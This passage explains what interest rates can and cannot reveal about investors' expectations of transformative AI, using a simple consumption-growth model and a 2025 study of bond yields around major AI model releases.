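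Low interest rates are much better evidence against investors being confident in transformative AI than against their giving it a modest chance. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that consumption will be ten times higher in 30 years, and otherwise expect it to grow 2% a year. In the same simple model, that chance raises the 30-year real interest rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, because an extra dollar is worth little to people who are ten times richer. If the tenfold rise were certain, the rate would increase by about 5.7 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a 0.6-point increase, but not a 5.7-point one.

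Looking at rates immediately after AI announcements removes some of these other influences. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. The sample includes few releases and predates most of the recent rise in AI capabilities.

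A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that investors expected an economic boom, feared a catastrophe, or saw AI companies borrowing heavily to build data centres. The first would be a reason to plan for rapid growth and the second a reason to restrict dangerous models, so a government would need evidence about AI capabilities to know how to respond.
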